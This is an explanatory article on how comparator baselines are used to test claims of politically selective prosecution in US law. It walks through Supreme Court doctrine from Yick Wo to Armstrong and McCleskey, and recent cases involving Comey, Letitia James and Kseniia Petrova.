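# Comparator baselines for detecting selective enforcement against political opponents

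## What a comparator baseline is and what it can show

A comparator baseline is a measure of how prosecutors usually treat people who did much the same thing as a particular defendant. Defence lawyers, judges and researchers use it to test a claim of selective prosecution, which means charging someone on a forbidden ground, such as political belief, while similar people go uncharged. The people in the comparison, called comparators, form the comparator set, and a stated rule determines who belongs in it. The baseline is usually the percentage of the set that prosecutors charged. If the set is too small for a percentage, the baseline is a description of what normally happens to such people, which may be a fine, a warning or, often, nothing.

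American politicians of both parties have complained of selective prosecution. Donald Trump raised the claim in 2023, when he faced charges over the storming of the US Capitol, and President Joe Biden's son Hunter raised it against gun and tax charges, but both claims failed (Jacobson, 2025, *Can James Comey use President Donald Trump's rhetoric as a legal defense?*). Since 2025, critics have made the same complaint about the Trump Justice Department's charges against former FBI director James Comey, New York attorney general Letitia James and others.

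A guilty defendant can still have been singled out for political reasons. Suppose a hundred officials misstate something on a mortgage form and prosecutors charge only the one who criticised the president. That official may well be guilty, and the trial may be fair, but prosecutors still chose the defendant for political reasons. The trial would not reveal this, because it considers only whether that official committed the offence. Even so, Little, in *Selective and vindictive prosecution* (2025), calls "but he's guilty" a powerful rejoinder, because courts are reluctant to find a bad motive behind a sound charge. A baseline can also help the prosecution. If prosecutors charge nearly everyone who does what the opponent did, the complaint of unequal treatment fails, however much the president dislikes the defendant.

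### Why prosecutors choose

No prosecutor can charge everyone who breaks the law. Jackson (1940), in *The Federal Prosecutor*, a speech he gave as attorney general to the country's chief federal prosecutors, said that even ten times the Justice Department's staff could not reach every probable federal violation. Prosecutors therefore pick cases, ideally those with the most flagrant offence, the greatest harm and the surest proof. Jackson worried that anyone who can choose cases can also choose defendants. There are so many crimes on the books that a prosecutor has a fair chance of finding a technical violation by almost anyone. He thought the danger was greatest when a prosecutor picks the person first and then searches for an offence, and he listed people "attached to the wrong political views" among the likely targets.

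His warning explains why the evidence in a case cannot show how the case began. An investigation that starts with a person will often find a real offence, and the resulting file may look much like the file from an investigation that started with a crime.

The Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution* turn this discretion into written policy. Once a federal prosecutor has probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a federal offence, the prosecutor may investigate further, bring charges, refer the case to another jurisdiction, arrange a non-criminal outcome or drop the case. A decision not to charge is called a declination. Prosecutors should charge only if they expect the evidence to secure a conviction. Even then, they may decline if prosecution would serve no substantial federal interest, another jurisdiction can prosecute effectively or a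 non-criminal remedy is adequate. The principles forbid prosecutors to consider a person's political associations, activities or beliefs, as Little notes. But they create no rights that a defendant can enforce, so a defendant who alleges political selection must rely on the Constitution and the two-part test that the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996).

### From conduct to charge

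Selection can happen at five points: a person does something, someone detects it, investigators look into it, an agency refers the matter to prosecutors, and prosecutors charge or decline. The later stages of the case against Letitia James are publicly known. Bill Pulte, who heads the federal agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, urged the Justice Department to prosecute her over alleged inaccuracies in mortgage applications. By Little's account, career prosecutors judged the facts insufficient. A newly installed US attorney, Lindsey Halligan, then took the case to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears the prosecutors' evidence in secret, without the defence, and decides whether there is probable cause. The grand jury indicted James, formally charging her, in October 2025. A judge later dismissed the indictment because Halligan's appointment was unlawful,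 and two further grand juries refused to indict James again, as Talking Points Memo recounts in *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* (2026). The dismissal left open how prosecutors treat other borrowers with similar paperwork.

Defendants normally raise selective prosecution before trial in a motion to dismiss, which is a request that the judge end the case. Discovery, in which a court orders one side to give its records to the other, matters a great deal in these cases because the government holds most of the records about people it did not charge.

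A baseline taken at one stage cannot detect bias at an earlier one. Suppose that 1,000 opponents of the government and 1,000 of its allies commit the same offence, and an agency looks for offenders mainly among the opponents. A baseline taken after that search could miss the bias completely.

| | Opponents | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Committed the offence | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agency referred to prosecutors | 100 | 10 |
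| Prosecutors charged | 60 | 6 |
| Charged, as a share of those referred | 60% | 60% |
| Charged, as a share of those who committed the offence | 6% | 0.6% |

A researcher who had only the prosecutors' files would correctly conclude that prosecutors treated opponents and allies equally, but would miss that an opponent was ten times as likely as an ally to be charged.

The dispute over Pulte concerns that earlier stage. Mother Jones' *Bill Pulte said he was cracking down on fraud* (2026) reports that his targets were almost all Democrats or, in one case, a Democratic appointee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has said it is investigating whether he misused his position to access the mortgage records of Trump's opponents. The lopsided list is suggestive, but it lacks a denominator, because nobody has published how many officials of each party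 have comparable discrepancies in their mortgage papers.

Selection can also occur at the investigation stage. In November 2026 a magistrate judge, Zia Faruqui, threw out charges that two former FBI officials had lied to Congress about Hunter Biden (Associated Press, *Judge cites 'weaponization' in tossing charges for ex-FBI agents*, 2026). An FBI agent had testified that the inquiry opened one day after a televised speech in which Trump revisited his 2020 election defeat, and that the FBI's director demanded constant updates, which the agent found unusual. A comparison of charging decisions alone would miss this. A better comparison would measure how often the FBI opens inquiries into old congressional testimony and identify what prompts them.

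Official statistics start too late to help much with the early stages. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (2025) found that US attorneys prosecuted 61% of the suspects in matters they concluded in fiscal 2023, and 70% in both immigration and drug cases. A baseline charging rate computed from the public file of suspects for that year would overstate how often a referral leads to a charge because, according to the catalogue entry for the National Science Foundation's *Federal Justice Statistics Program*, the file leaves out every matter that US attorneys declined immediately. The wider data collection begins at arrest, according to the bureau's notice *Federal Justice Statistics Program datasets are now available* (2025), so it holds nothing on people whose conduct no one detected.

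Comparators are easier to find when the alleged offence was public. In May 2025, Comey posted a photograph on Instagram of seashells spelling "86 47", which Trump's allies called an incitement to violence against the 47th president. *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case* (Roberts 2026) describes the 11-month investigation by three agencies that preceded his indictment by a grand jury. Detecting the post took no effort, and anyone can search for other people who posted something similar. But the evidence for most alleged offences by politicians is in tax returns, bank files or classified systems, which outsiders cannot search.

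### The San Francisco laundries

The simplest complete comparison in American law is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1886. San Francisco let anyone run a laundry in a brick or stone building but required its board of supervisors' consent for one in a wooden building. Of the city's roughly 320 laundries, about 310 were wooden, and Chinese subjects ran about 240. Yick Wo had worked in the same building for 22 years, and both the fire wardens and the health officer had inspected and approved it. The board still refused him consent. A court then fined him $10 for breaking the ordinances, with a day in jail for each dollar he failed to pay.

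According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the board refused all of the roughly 200 Chinese applicants. It granted the petitions of about 80 other applicants and refused one. The refusal rate was therefore 100% for Chinese applicants and a little over 1% for the rest.

The case also shows why it matters which stage of enforcement is compared. The city had arrested more than 150 Chinese launderers for working without the board's consent and had left the 80-odd other laundries alone. That difference alone had an innocent explanation, because the board had given nearly all the others its consent. The discrimination was in the board's earlier decisions about who received consent.

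The inference from numbers to motive was unusually safe for several reasons. One board had decided every application under one ordinance, and the list of applicants was complete, so nobody could accuse the lawyers of picking convenient comparators. Inspections had ruled out fire and health as reasons for refusing the two men before the Court. The city also admitted the figures, adding only that the 80-odd other laundries had no scaffolds on their roofs. This was an early attempt to point to a difference between the groups, but the Court still found that they operated under similar conditions. It could see no reason for the pattern except hostility to the applicants' race and nationality, and held that officials may not apply a fair law "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". The American Institute in Taiwan's *Yick Wo v. Hopkins (1886)* describes the decision as the first in which the Court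 inferred discrimination from data about how officials applied a law.

Political cases offer few of these advantages. Permit applications produce a list of everyone who applied, but there is no list of everyone who could be prosecuted for an offence such as mortgage fraud. Offences also vary more than laundries do. It is much harder to rule out a hidden factor, meaning an unrecorded difference between cases that could explain unequal treatment without bias.

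### Three groups to compare with

Protect Democracy's *Assessing the Trump DOJ's investigations and prosecutions* (2025) offers three questions for spotting a politicised case, including whether the charges "would have been brought against anyone else". The advocacy group answered yes for the federal cases against Trump and largely no for those against his opponents. It judged what was normal without counting cases, so a reader who distrusts the group has little to check. Counting cases requires deciding who "anyone else" is. The three main candidates are political allies of the government who did the same thing, ordinary defendants, and people the same office dealt with in the past.

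Allies give the most direct test of partisanship, because the conduct stays the same while the political side changes. But there are few allies to compare, since few people hold high office and fewer still have done the particular thing in question. In the mortgage affair, the only known Republican comparator is Todd Blanche, now attorney general. Mother Jones, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that Pulte looked into Blanche's mortgages after Blanche had criticised the efforts against Democrats. A defender of Pulte could cite Blanche as proof that the crackdown reached both parties, while a critic could count him as one more person who had crossed Pulte. With so few comparators, how one person is classified can reverse the result.

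Ordinary defendants far outnumber politicians. Kseniia Petrova, a Russian-born scientist at Harvard Medical School, faced smuggling charges after customs officers found undeclared frog embryos in her luggage in February 2025. She was not a politician, but her lawyers tied the case to the administration's campaign against Harvard and to her own legal fight against deportation, and argued that the government rarely brings criminal charges for such conduct. The natural comparators were other travellers with undeclared items. In October 2026 a judge upheld a ruling that she had shown enough to see government records about them. *The Justice Department's Abandoned Frog Embryo Smuggling Case* (Schumer, 2026) counts her among at least four defendants to get that far in Trump's second term. On 3 November prosecutors dropped the case, calling her claims meritless and the cost of continuing too high,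 so nobody ever calculated the baseline.

The US attorney, Leah Foley, objected that the order covered passenger encounters regardless of how people carried the items, whether they had planned it or how strong the evidence of intent was, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Federal judge dismisses case against Russian-born scientist accused of smuggling frog embryos* (2026). Her objection matters because a large comparison set tends to mix serious cases with trivial ones. Ordinary defendants are also an imperfect comparison for a politician because they are neither famous nor in office. The Justice Department's principles let prosecutors weigh deterrence, and a charge against a well-known person may deter more people than a charge against an unknown one. If prosecutors are harder on prominent people in general, a baseline of ordinary defendants will make every charged politician look singled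 out, regardless of party.

Comparing a prosecution with the same office's past practice avoids some of these problems, since the institution and the law stay roughly constant while we look for what changed. Sometimes the comparison is within a single matter. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Comey over a leak connected with a 2016 newspaper article. His lawyer says that two teams of prosecutors investigated the same article during Trump's first term and both decided to charge no one (Common Dreams, *Trump DOJ Charges Ex-FBI Chief James Comey a Third Time*, 2026). New evidence could explain such a reversal, so the comparison mainly puts pressure on the government to produce some. Courts also treat this kind of history as evidence of vindictive prosecution, meaning a charge that punishes someone for exercising a legal right.

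Past practice can also supply office-wide rates. In his written opinion on the two FBI officials, Faruqui noted that over ten years the government had dismissed 0.5% of the cases it began by criminal complaint, a charging document that needs no grand jury. During eight weeks when the National Guard was deployed in Washington, the government moved to dismiss 21% of them, according to The New Republic's *Judge Rips Into Trump DOJ for Blatant Election Interference Ploy* (2026). This jump is good evidence that the government was charging cases it could not sustain. It is weaker evidence of political targeting, because the figures cover complaint cases of every kind.

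General policy changes are the main threat to this third baseline. The US attorney's office in Washington declined 66% of cases in 2023, and by fiscal 2025 its rate had fallen below the previous low of 22%, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A defendant charged in 2025 could truthfully say that the office would probably have declined the case two years earlier, but so could many defendants with no involvement in politics.

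The three baselines are most informative together. Prosecutors may treat opponents more harshly than allies because they single out opponents or because they favour allies, and comparing only those two groups doesn't show which. Suppose prosecutors charge 60% of opponents and 10% of allies for the same conduct. If they also charge 60% of ordinary people, the opponents got normal treatment and the allies got favours. If they charge 10% of ordinary people, the opponents were the exception. The difference affects the remedy, since dropping a case that prosecutors would have brought against anyone only extends the favour to the opponent. Allies do sometimes get favours. In 2025 the Justice Department's leadership told prosecutors in New York to drop their indictment of the city's mayor, Eric Adams, whom Protect Democracy describes as a Trump ally. The interim US attorney there resigned after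 questioning the instruction.

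## The two-part test for selective prosecution in US law

A judge will act on a comparison of this kind only if it supports a claim under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The claim has two elements. The first, discriminatory effect, means that prosecutors did not prosecute similarly situated people outside the targeted group. "Similarly situated" comparators are alike in every respect that matters to the charging decision. The second, discriminatory purpose, means that prosecutors charged the defendant at least partly because of a forbidden ground.

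A claim normally goes through these steps:

1. The judge begins with the presumption of regularity, which is the assumption that prosecutors acted properly. The defendant has to overcome it.
2. A defendant who needs the government's records asks for discovery. To get it, the defendant must offer "some evidence" of discriminatory effect and some evidence of discriminatory purpose.
3. To win the claim itself, the defendant needs "clear evidence" of both.
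4. A defendant who wins asks the judge to dismiss the charges, although the Supreme Court has never decided whether dismissal is the right remedy when prosecutors chose someone because of race.

The Supreme Court developed this test mainly in cases that defendants lost. In each one, something was missing from the defendant's comparison.

### Selectivity alone is lawful

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Oyler v. Boles* (1962) concerned a West Virginia law that required a life sentence on a third serious conviction. William Oyler, one of two prisoners who challenged it, said he was the only one of six eligible men sentenced in his county over 15 years to receive the life term. He also cited prison records of 904 offenders across the state who had escaped it.

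The Court found two gaps in these figures. First, nothing indicated that prosecutors had known about the other men's earlier convictions, since officials may have compiled the records only after the men reached prison. The figures therefore did not show that prosecutors had chosen to spare them. Second, even a deliberate choice to spare most offenders would have been lawful unless prosecutors based it on "an unjustifiable standard such as race, religion, or other arbitrary classification", which the prisoners had not alleged. A defendant who proves only that prosecutors rarely enforce a law has therefore not shown a constitutional violation.

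### The draft resisters

The case closest to political prosecution is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wayte v. United States* (1985). In July 1980 a presidential proclamation required young men to register for a possible military draft. Two years later, an estimated 674,000 of the roughly 9 million men covered had not registered. The Selective Service, the agency in charge, had no practical way to find them, because the addresses in Social Security files were out of date and the law kept it from making effective use of tax records. It adopted a policy of passive enforcement, pursuing only men who wrote to say they had refused to register or whom others reported. Wayte had written to the president and the agency, promising never to register. When nobody replied, he wrote again and offered to keep the agency informed of where he was.

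The Selective Service sent these men warning letters, prosecutors sent more by registered mail, and FBI agents usually visited before any charge. Officials called this the "beg" policy, and anyone who then registered escaped prosecution. The agency referred 286 men to the Justice Department, which had indicted 13 of them by the time the trial court considered Wayte's claim. The lower courts described all 13 as "vocal" opponents of registration, though some had made no statement except their letter to the government.

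Whether there was a discriminatory effect depended largely on the choice of comparators. The government had charged about one in 52,000 of all the men who failed to register, and those it charged were vocal. Among men referred to prosecutors, the rate was about one in 22. The Supreme Court found that the government had treated alike the men who had come to the agency's attention, because any of them could avoid prosecution by registering, however loudly he protested. The government had also left alone critics of registration who did not say they had personally refused to register.

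The Court added that Wayte would have lost even if he had proved a discriminatory effect, because he had not proved a discriminatory purpose. Justice Department officials had predicted in memoranda that the first defendants would be vocal objectors and would complain of retaliation. In a draft letter, the official responsible for enforcement wrote that a quiet resister was about as likely to be prosecuted as to be struck by lightning. The Court held that foreseeing this effect was not enough. It applied a rule from a 1979 sex discrimination case, which required proof that officials acted at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," the effect on the group. The government had another reason to rely on resisters' own letters, which identified offenders at little expense and were strong evidence that the writers had refused knowingly. To win, Wayte needed evidence that officials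 chose the passive policy in order to reach critics.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a dissent that Justice William Brennan joined, argued that the majority had examined the wrong stage of enforcement. Wayte was challenging how the government had assembled its list of suspects, and Marshall reasoned that treating everyone on a biased list equally does not remove the bias. He said the majority's approach would also have defeated the claim in Yick Wo, since nearly all the launderers violating the ordinance were Chinese. The majority answered that the list included every reported nonregistrant, vocal or not, and that nothing showed an intent to punish speech.

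The ruling makes selective prosecution hard to prove when enforcement depends on complaints. If an agency acts on tips and most tips concern the president's opponents, the government can say it treated everyone it heard about the same way. A defendant would then have to show that officials solicited the tips or adopted the system because of whom it would catch.

### Twenty-four crack cases

In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court settled what a defendant must produce to get discovery. In 1992 federal prosecutors in California charged Christopher Armstrong and four other men, all of them black, with dealing crack cocaine. The federal penalty for the amount charged was ten years to life, compared with three to five years in state court (McAdams, *Race and Selective Prosecution*, 1998). The defendants argued that prosecutors would have left them to the state courts if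 they had not been black.

Their main evidence was a list of the 24 crack cases that the local federal public defender's office had closed in 1991, in which every defendant was black. The trial judge was troubled by this and ordered the government to identify similar cases from the previous three years, state the defendants' races and explain its charging criteria. The government refused, the judge dismissed the case, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1.

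The list failed because it contained only people whom prosecutors had charged. It did not identify anyone of another race whom they could have charged with the same offences but had not. If every large-scale crack dealer in the district had been black, prosecutors who ignored race would have produced the same list.

The appeals court had filled this gap by presuming that people of all races commit all types of crime. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption, citing figures showing that more than 90% of people sentenced for crack trafficking in 1994 were black and that 93.4% of convicted LSD dealers were white. These figures are weak evidence about who commits the crimes, because they count only people whom prosecutors had already chosen to charge. Still, the defendants offered little evidence to the contrary. One defence lawyer reported that a drug treatment worker had said there were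 as many white users and dealers as minority ones. Another said that in his experience many crack defendants in state court were not black. The Court dismissed this as hearsay and anecdote, and suggested that the defendants could have looked for dealers of other races whom federal officers knew about but only the state had prosecuted.

The Court left open one possible exception to the need for comparators, for cases in which prosecutors directly admit a discriminatory purpose. McAdams describes an appeals court decision from the same year that relied on this possibility. Prosecutors had charged Al Jibori with entering the country on a false Swedish passport, a charge they apparently seldom brought. They explained that he, like the World Trade Center bombers, was a Middle Easterner travelling on an altered Swedish passport. The appeals court allowed discovery because of that explanation and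 said it would have refused if the government had kept quiet. McAdams concluded that prosecutors would learn not to make such admissions.

President Trump has spoken publicly about his opponents, and Letitia James's motion to dismiss her mortgage case cited "six years of direct evidence of genuine animus", according to *Comey, James, and 'Animus Through a Megaphone'* (Roberts, 2025). But the question the Supreme Court left open concerns admissions by prosecutors, so a defendant who relies on a president's statements would probably still have to connect them to the people who sought the indictment. James's case ended on other grounds, without a decision on this point.

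### National figures and the individual case

In *United States v. Bass* (2002), the defendant relied on national statistics rather than a small list of cases like the one in *Armstrong*. John Bass, a black man, was charged in Michigan with two killings, and the government sought the death penalty. He cited a Justice Department survey showing that the government charged black people with offences eligible for the death penalty more than twice as often as white people, and that it made plea bargains more often with white defendants. An appeals court found this sufficient for discovery, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in a brief unsigned opinion.

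The Court explained that raw charging totals "say nothing about charges brought against similarly situated defendants". Prosecutors might charge twice as many people in one group because they are harsher towards it, or because twice as many of its members committed killings of the relevant kind. The survey's totals could not separate these explanations. A count of indicted Democrats and Republicans would have the same defect. The plea figures helped Bass even less, since prosecutors had offered him a plea bargain and he had turned it down. The Court did not decide whether national figures could ever be enough, or whether a defendant needs figures on the people who made the decision in his own case.

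Better statistics can remove that defect and still fall short on purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) concerned a black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers presented a study by David Baldus and two colleagues of more than 2,000 murder cases in the state. Sorted by the race of defendant and victim, the cases looked like this:

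| Defendant and victim | Prosecutors sought the death penalty | Defendant received it |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15% | 1% |

Baldus then used a model that controlled for 39 nonracial factors, and defendants charged with killing white people were still 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing black people. The trial court thought the data incomplete and the models unstable. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but still ruled against McCleskey, by five votes to four.

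The majority held that he had to prove the decision-makers "in his case" acted with a discriminatory purpose. His own expert had testified that the models described average effects and could not be used to determine what had happened to any one defendant. The majority also required "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that officials had abused their discretion.

However, the Court did not rule out all statistical evidence. It noted that it had accepted statistics in jury-selection and employment cases, where one body makes many decisions under fairly uniform criteria and can be asked to explain them. Baldus, by contrast, had combined decisions by hundreds of juries and by prosecutors elected in different counties. A baseline drawn from the decisions of a single US attorney, or from cases that one attorney general personally approved, would avoid much of this objection. But it would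 contain far fewer cases, and the Court was also wary of small samples.

### The government holds the records

Under these rulings, defendants can obtain the government's files on people it did not charge only if they already have some evidence about such people. McAdams quotes another scholar who calls this "a Catch-22 type bind". The ordinary rule on discovery in federal criminal cases does not solve the problem, because in *Armstrong* the Court read it as covering documents that help a defendant answer the evidence of guilt, not documents about why the prosecutor brought the case.

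Wayte had also been unable to get evidence from the government. The trial judge ordered the government to hand over certain documents and to let Edwin Meese, a senior adviser to President Reagan, testify. When the government refused, the judge dismissed the indictment. The Supreme Court later rejected Wayte's claim on the evidence already before it, saying that he had not properly raised the discovery issue. Marshall objected that a court cannot fairly reject a claim for lack of proof while the government may be withholding that proof.

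How hard it is for a defendant to find comparators depends on the offence. Armstrong could at least have searched state court records. McAdams imagines a racist federal inspector who checks only food businesses owned by members of minorities. An owner charged as a result could not inspect his white competitors' kitchens to find out whether they broke the same rules. The Supreme Court traces the comparator requirement to a 1905 case. In that case, a Chinese man named Ah Sin complained that San Francisco enforced a ban on gambling behind barricaded doors only against Chinese people. McAdams observes that Ah Sin could hardly have proved that white people were doing the same without breaking down their doors.

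The problem is smaller for public conduct such as Comey's seashell post. In a case about an unlawful strike by federal employees, the defendant could point to more than 297 strikers whom prosecutors had not charged. Later sections cover where outsiders can find records and how closely a comparator must match the defendant.

### Why the bar is high

The Supreme Court has given three main reasons for making selective prosecution claims hard to bring. The first is the separation of powers. The Constitution requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and federal prosecutors act on his behalf, so a judge who second-guesses a charge intrudes on the executive's work. Second, judges are less able than prosecutors to weigh the strength of a case, its deterrent value and the government's priorities, which the Congressional Research Service describes as often practical rather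 than legal considerations. Third, the Court warned in *Wayte* that an inquiry into motive delays the trial, may discourage prosecutors from enforcing the law and can reveal enforcement policy to potential offenders. Discovery can cause many of the same problems, so the *Armstrong* Court set a demanding standard for obtaining it as well.

A person who was wrongly singled out cannot easily sue afterwards either. Woolhandler, Nash and Collins (2023) point out that someone seeking damages for a past prosecution must allege both that the prosecutor had a bad motive and that there was no probable cause. Political opponents who did break the law therefore cannot bring such a claim. They add that many critics think the Court's standards for claims of bad-faith prosecution are too restrictive.

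McAdams frames the criticism as a choice between an easy standard, which makes innocent prosecutors answer baseless claims, and a strict one, which lets real discrimination go undetected. He faults the Court for saying it had balanced these harms when it had estimated neither. Under his alternative, a judge could order discovery after finding a reasonable basis for thinking that prosecutors charge a significantly higher share of offenders in the defendant's group than of other offenders. The defendant would not have to find the uncharged offenders, because the judge could combine the defendant's evidence with reasonable assumptions about how many there are. In the inspection example, a judge might assume that at least some white-owned businesses break food safety rules.

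McAdams's rule would be harder to apply to politicians, because it is easier to make a plausible guess about kitchens than about how many members of Congress have misstated something to a bank. The rule would still help when the disparity is so large that any reasonable guess leads to the same conclusion.

Zagel writes in *Prosecutorial Discretion and Its Constitutional Limits* that most judges do not regard abuse of charging discretion as a real problem and that little evidence contradicts them. But if defendants could not see prosecutors' files, evidence would be scarce even if abuse were common.

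Criticism of the presumption of regularity has become more direct since Trump returned to office. One 2026 proposal would abolish the presumption for selective prosecution claims or greatly weaken it. The argument is that judges should not assume good faith when a president has publicly demanded charges against his perceived enemies, while members of his cabinet who allegedly did similar or worse things have not been charged.

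Many judges have already lost confidence in the government in other kinds of litigation. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* reports that judges across the ideological spectrum have stopped giving the administration the usual benefit of the doubt, and the site links the shift to the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Cook*. That case concerned the president's attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor, so it does not settle how judges should treat a decision to prosecute. But the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, says most judges still accept the Justice Department's assertions at face value.

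The obvious objections to abolishing the presumption are the Court's old reasons for it. More defendants would bring weak claims, and judges would spend more time examining prosecutors' motives. If judges withdrew the presumption from only one administration, they would also be ranking presidents by trustworthiness, which would look partisan to that president's supporters. Abolishing it for every administration would avoid that problem but would burden prosecutors who had done nothing to lose the courts' trust.

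Removing the presumption might also achieve less than its supporters hope. A defendant might no longer need "clear evidence" to win, but would still have to prove that similarly situated people went uncharged. Someone in Armstrong's position would still have a list of 24 names and no comparators. A looser discovery rule, such as the one McAdams proposes, would address that problem more directly.

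### How often defendants win

Successful selective prosecution claims were "extremely rare" even before *Armstrong*, according to Zagel. McAdams found only one published decision, from California in 1985, that dismissed a criminal charge for racially selective prosecution, and the court did so because the government had disobeyed a discovery order.

McAdams found three successful claims against federal prosecutors on any ground, all from 1969 to 1972. Two of them concerned dissent. In one, the government had prosecuted only four people in Hawaii for refusing to answer census questions, and all four had led protests against the census. They named six other people who had refused completely and were not charged. In the other, an appeals court reversed convictions for a disturbance on government property because officials had tolerated similar disturbances and objected to the defendants' ideas.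 It helped both groups of defendants that the comparators' conduct was public or known to them personally. McAdams's count is from 1998, so it does not cover the recent cases.

Defendants in Trump's second term have had mixed results. A federal court in New Jersey rejected sitting Democratic congresswoman LaMonica McIver's claims of selective enforcement and vindictive prosecution (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). The government still relies on the older cases. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) cited *Wayte* on prosecutors' "broad discretion" when it opposed a motion by a man who said it had charged him with assaulting a federal officer because of his views. A few defendants, including Petrova, have obtained discovery, though an order for records falls well short of a finding that prosecutors discriminated.

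## How similar a comparator must be

The list in *Armstrong* contained no comparators. A defendant who finds some must still show that they are similar enough, and judges describe the required similarity in the language of scientific experiments. Researchers testing a drug give it to one group of patients and withhold it from an otherwise similar control group. If only the first group recovers, the drug is the likely reason.

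Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall applied this idea to prosecutions in *United States v. Aguilar* (1989), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Arizona and other western states. The comparators are the control group and must be "the same in all relevant respects" as the defendant, except that the defendant was, for instance, exercising free-speech rights. If prosecutors charge only those who spoke out, a judge can infer discrimination. If the comparators also differ from the defendant in other ways, one of those differences may explain the charge.

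The *Aguilar* defendants had run what Hall called a modern-day underground railroad. They brought Central Americans across the Mexican border to churches in Arizona that offered sanctuary, and sent many of them on to Chicago. According to the Ninth Circuit's *U.S. v. Gutierrez* (1992), the right comparators were large, organised smugglers who worked for profit. This choice was unlikely to help the defendants, because commercial smuggling rings are an obvious target for prosecutors, and comparators whom the government also charges don't support a claim of selective enforcement.

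Most disputes are about the word "relevant", since no two offenders are alike in every respect.

### The census refusers

The Hawaiian census case, *United States v. Steele* (1972), came close to Hall's ideal. Prosecutors charged the four protest leaders but not six quieter people who also refused to answer. Judge Danielle Forrest, in *United States v. Nathan Wilson* (2024), explained that the only difference between the two groups was constitutionally protected speech. The Ninth Circuit threw out the *Steele* convictions and called focusing enforcement on vocal offenders "inherently suspect."

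Six comparators were enough because the match was so close. Refusing a census form is an all-or-nothing offence, so prosecutors have little room to argue that one refusal was more serious than another. Few of the crimes that prosecutors allege against politicians are all-or-nothing.

### A strict definition and a looser one

In *United States v. Smith* (2000), Judge Edward Carnes wrote one of the strictest definitions of a comparator for the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Alabama. Frank Smith and Connie Tyree were appealing their convictions for breaking absentee-voting laws in Greene County, Alabama, in the November 1994 election. Under the definition, which Forrest later quoted alongside Hall's, a comparator must have committed the same basic crime as the defendant in substantially the same way. Prosecuting the comparator must have the same deterrent value and fit the government's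 enforcement priorities in the same way, and the evidence must be at least as strong as the evidence against the defendant.

Suppose a senator has criticised the president, and prosecutors charge the senator with listing a holiday home as a main residence on a mortgage form. The search for comparators starts with everyone who has misled a lender.

| Condition | Innocent explanation it rules out | Comparators it rules out |
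|---|---|---|
| Same basic crime | The others broke a less serious law | People who lied on other kinds of loan |
| Substantially the same manner | The senator's version was worse | People who misstated their income instead |
| Same deterrent value | Charging a senator sends a stronger warning | Almost everyone who is not famous |
| Same fit with enforcement priorities | Prosecutors had begun a campaign against this kind of fraud | People whose conduct falls outside the campaign |
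| Evidence at least as strong | The others would probably have been acquitted | People whom nobody investigated closely |

The last two conditions can hide the bias that the comparison is meant to find. If agents investigate only the president's critics, they will collect strong evidence only against critics, and the president's allies will fail the evidence condition. If the government defines its priorities to cover mainly opponents, few allies will fit them. Yet a court can't simply drop these conditions, because prosecutors have good reason to pass over weak cases even when they aren't favouring anyone.

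Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Smith* (2000) reported that the Eleventh Circuit set out its definition of "similarly situated" while rejecting the selective prosecution claim. The defendants asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing in the *Smith v USA Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that the definition made such claims "impossible to prove". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia has observed that courts read the term narrowly.

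The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, worded the test more loosely in *United States v. Lewis* (2008). It defined a comparator as someone outside the protected group who committed "roughly the same crime under roughly the same circumstances" and escaped enforcement. Magistrate Judge Judith Dein relied on this test in Kseniia Petrova's case, in *Memorandum of Decision and Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

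The word "roughly" gives a trial judge only limited freedom, because under *Lewis* the judge must also assess every material fact and consider the factors that may legitimately lead prosecutors to charge one person and not another. Those factors could include everything in the *Smith* definition. But a comparator who fails one of the *Smith* conditions is excluded, whereas a judge applying *Lewis* can decide that the difference was too small to matter.

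### Far-right defendants and antifa

In July 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied Hall's test to a case about political violence. Prosecutors had charged Robert Rundo and Robert Boman with rioting and conspiring to riot. They alleged that Rundo was a founding member of the Rise Above Movement, a militant white supremacist group whose members attacked counter-protesters at political rallies in 2017. The trial judge, Cormac Carney, dismissed the charges. He concluded that the government had prosecuted members of Rundo's group and ignored violence by antifa, a loose movement of far-left activists, because more people found the group's views offensive.

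Carney relied on six rallies at which he believed far-left groups had behaved at least as badly. Judge Milan Smith (2024), in *United States v. Rundo*, objected that this compared the conduct of crowds with that of individuals. At a Ku Klux Klan rally in 2016, several dozen antifa activists started a fight in which three people were stabbed. Nobody knew which of them had assaulted anyone, and some may have hurt no one. At another event, 100 to 150 agitators together smashed half a dozen windows.

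The defence could link specific acts to identifiable people at only one of the six events, a March 2017 rally in Huntington Beach. The opinion gives only the initials of these three people. The defence also cited Yvette Felarca, an activist, six times. But it had defined the proper comparators as violent left-wing people who attended the rallies in the indictment, and it had no evidence that Felarca had attended any of them or that federal officials knew of her. The court considered only the three people from Huntington Beach, held that they were not similarly situated either, and reinstated the charges.

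The allegations against Rundo were unusually detailed. Prosecutors said he had organised combat training, attacked people at several rallies and punched a police officer twice in the head. Much of the evidence came from the defendants themselves, who posted pictures and videos of the violence. Someone known to have fought at just one rally would match only a small part of that record.

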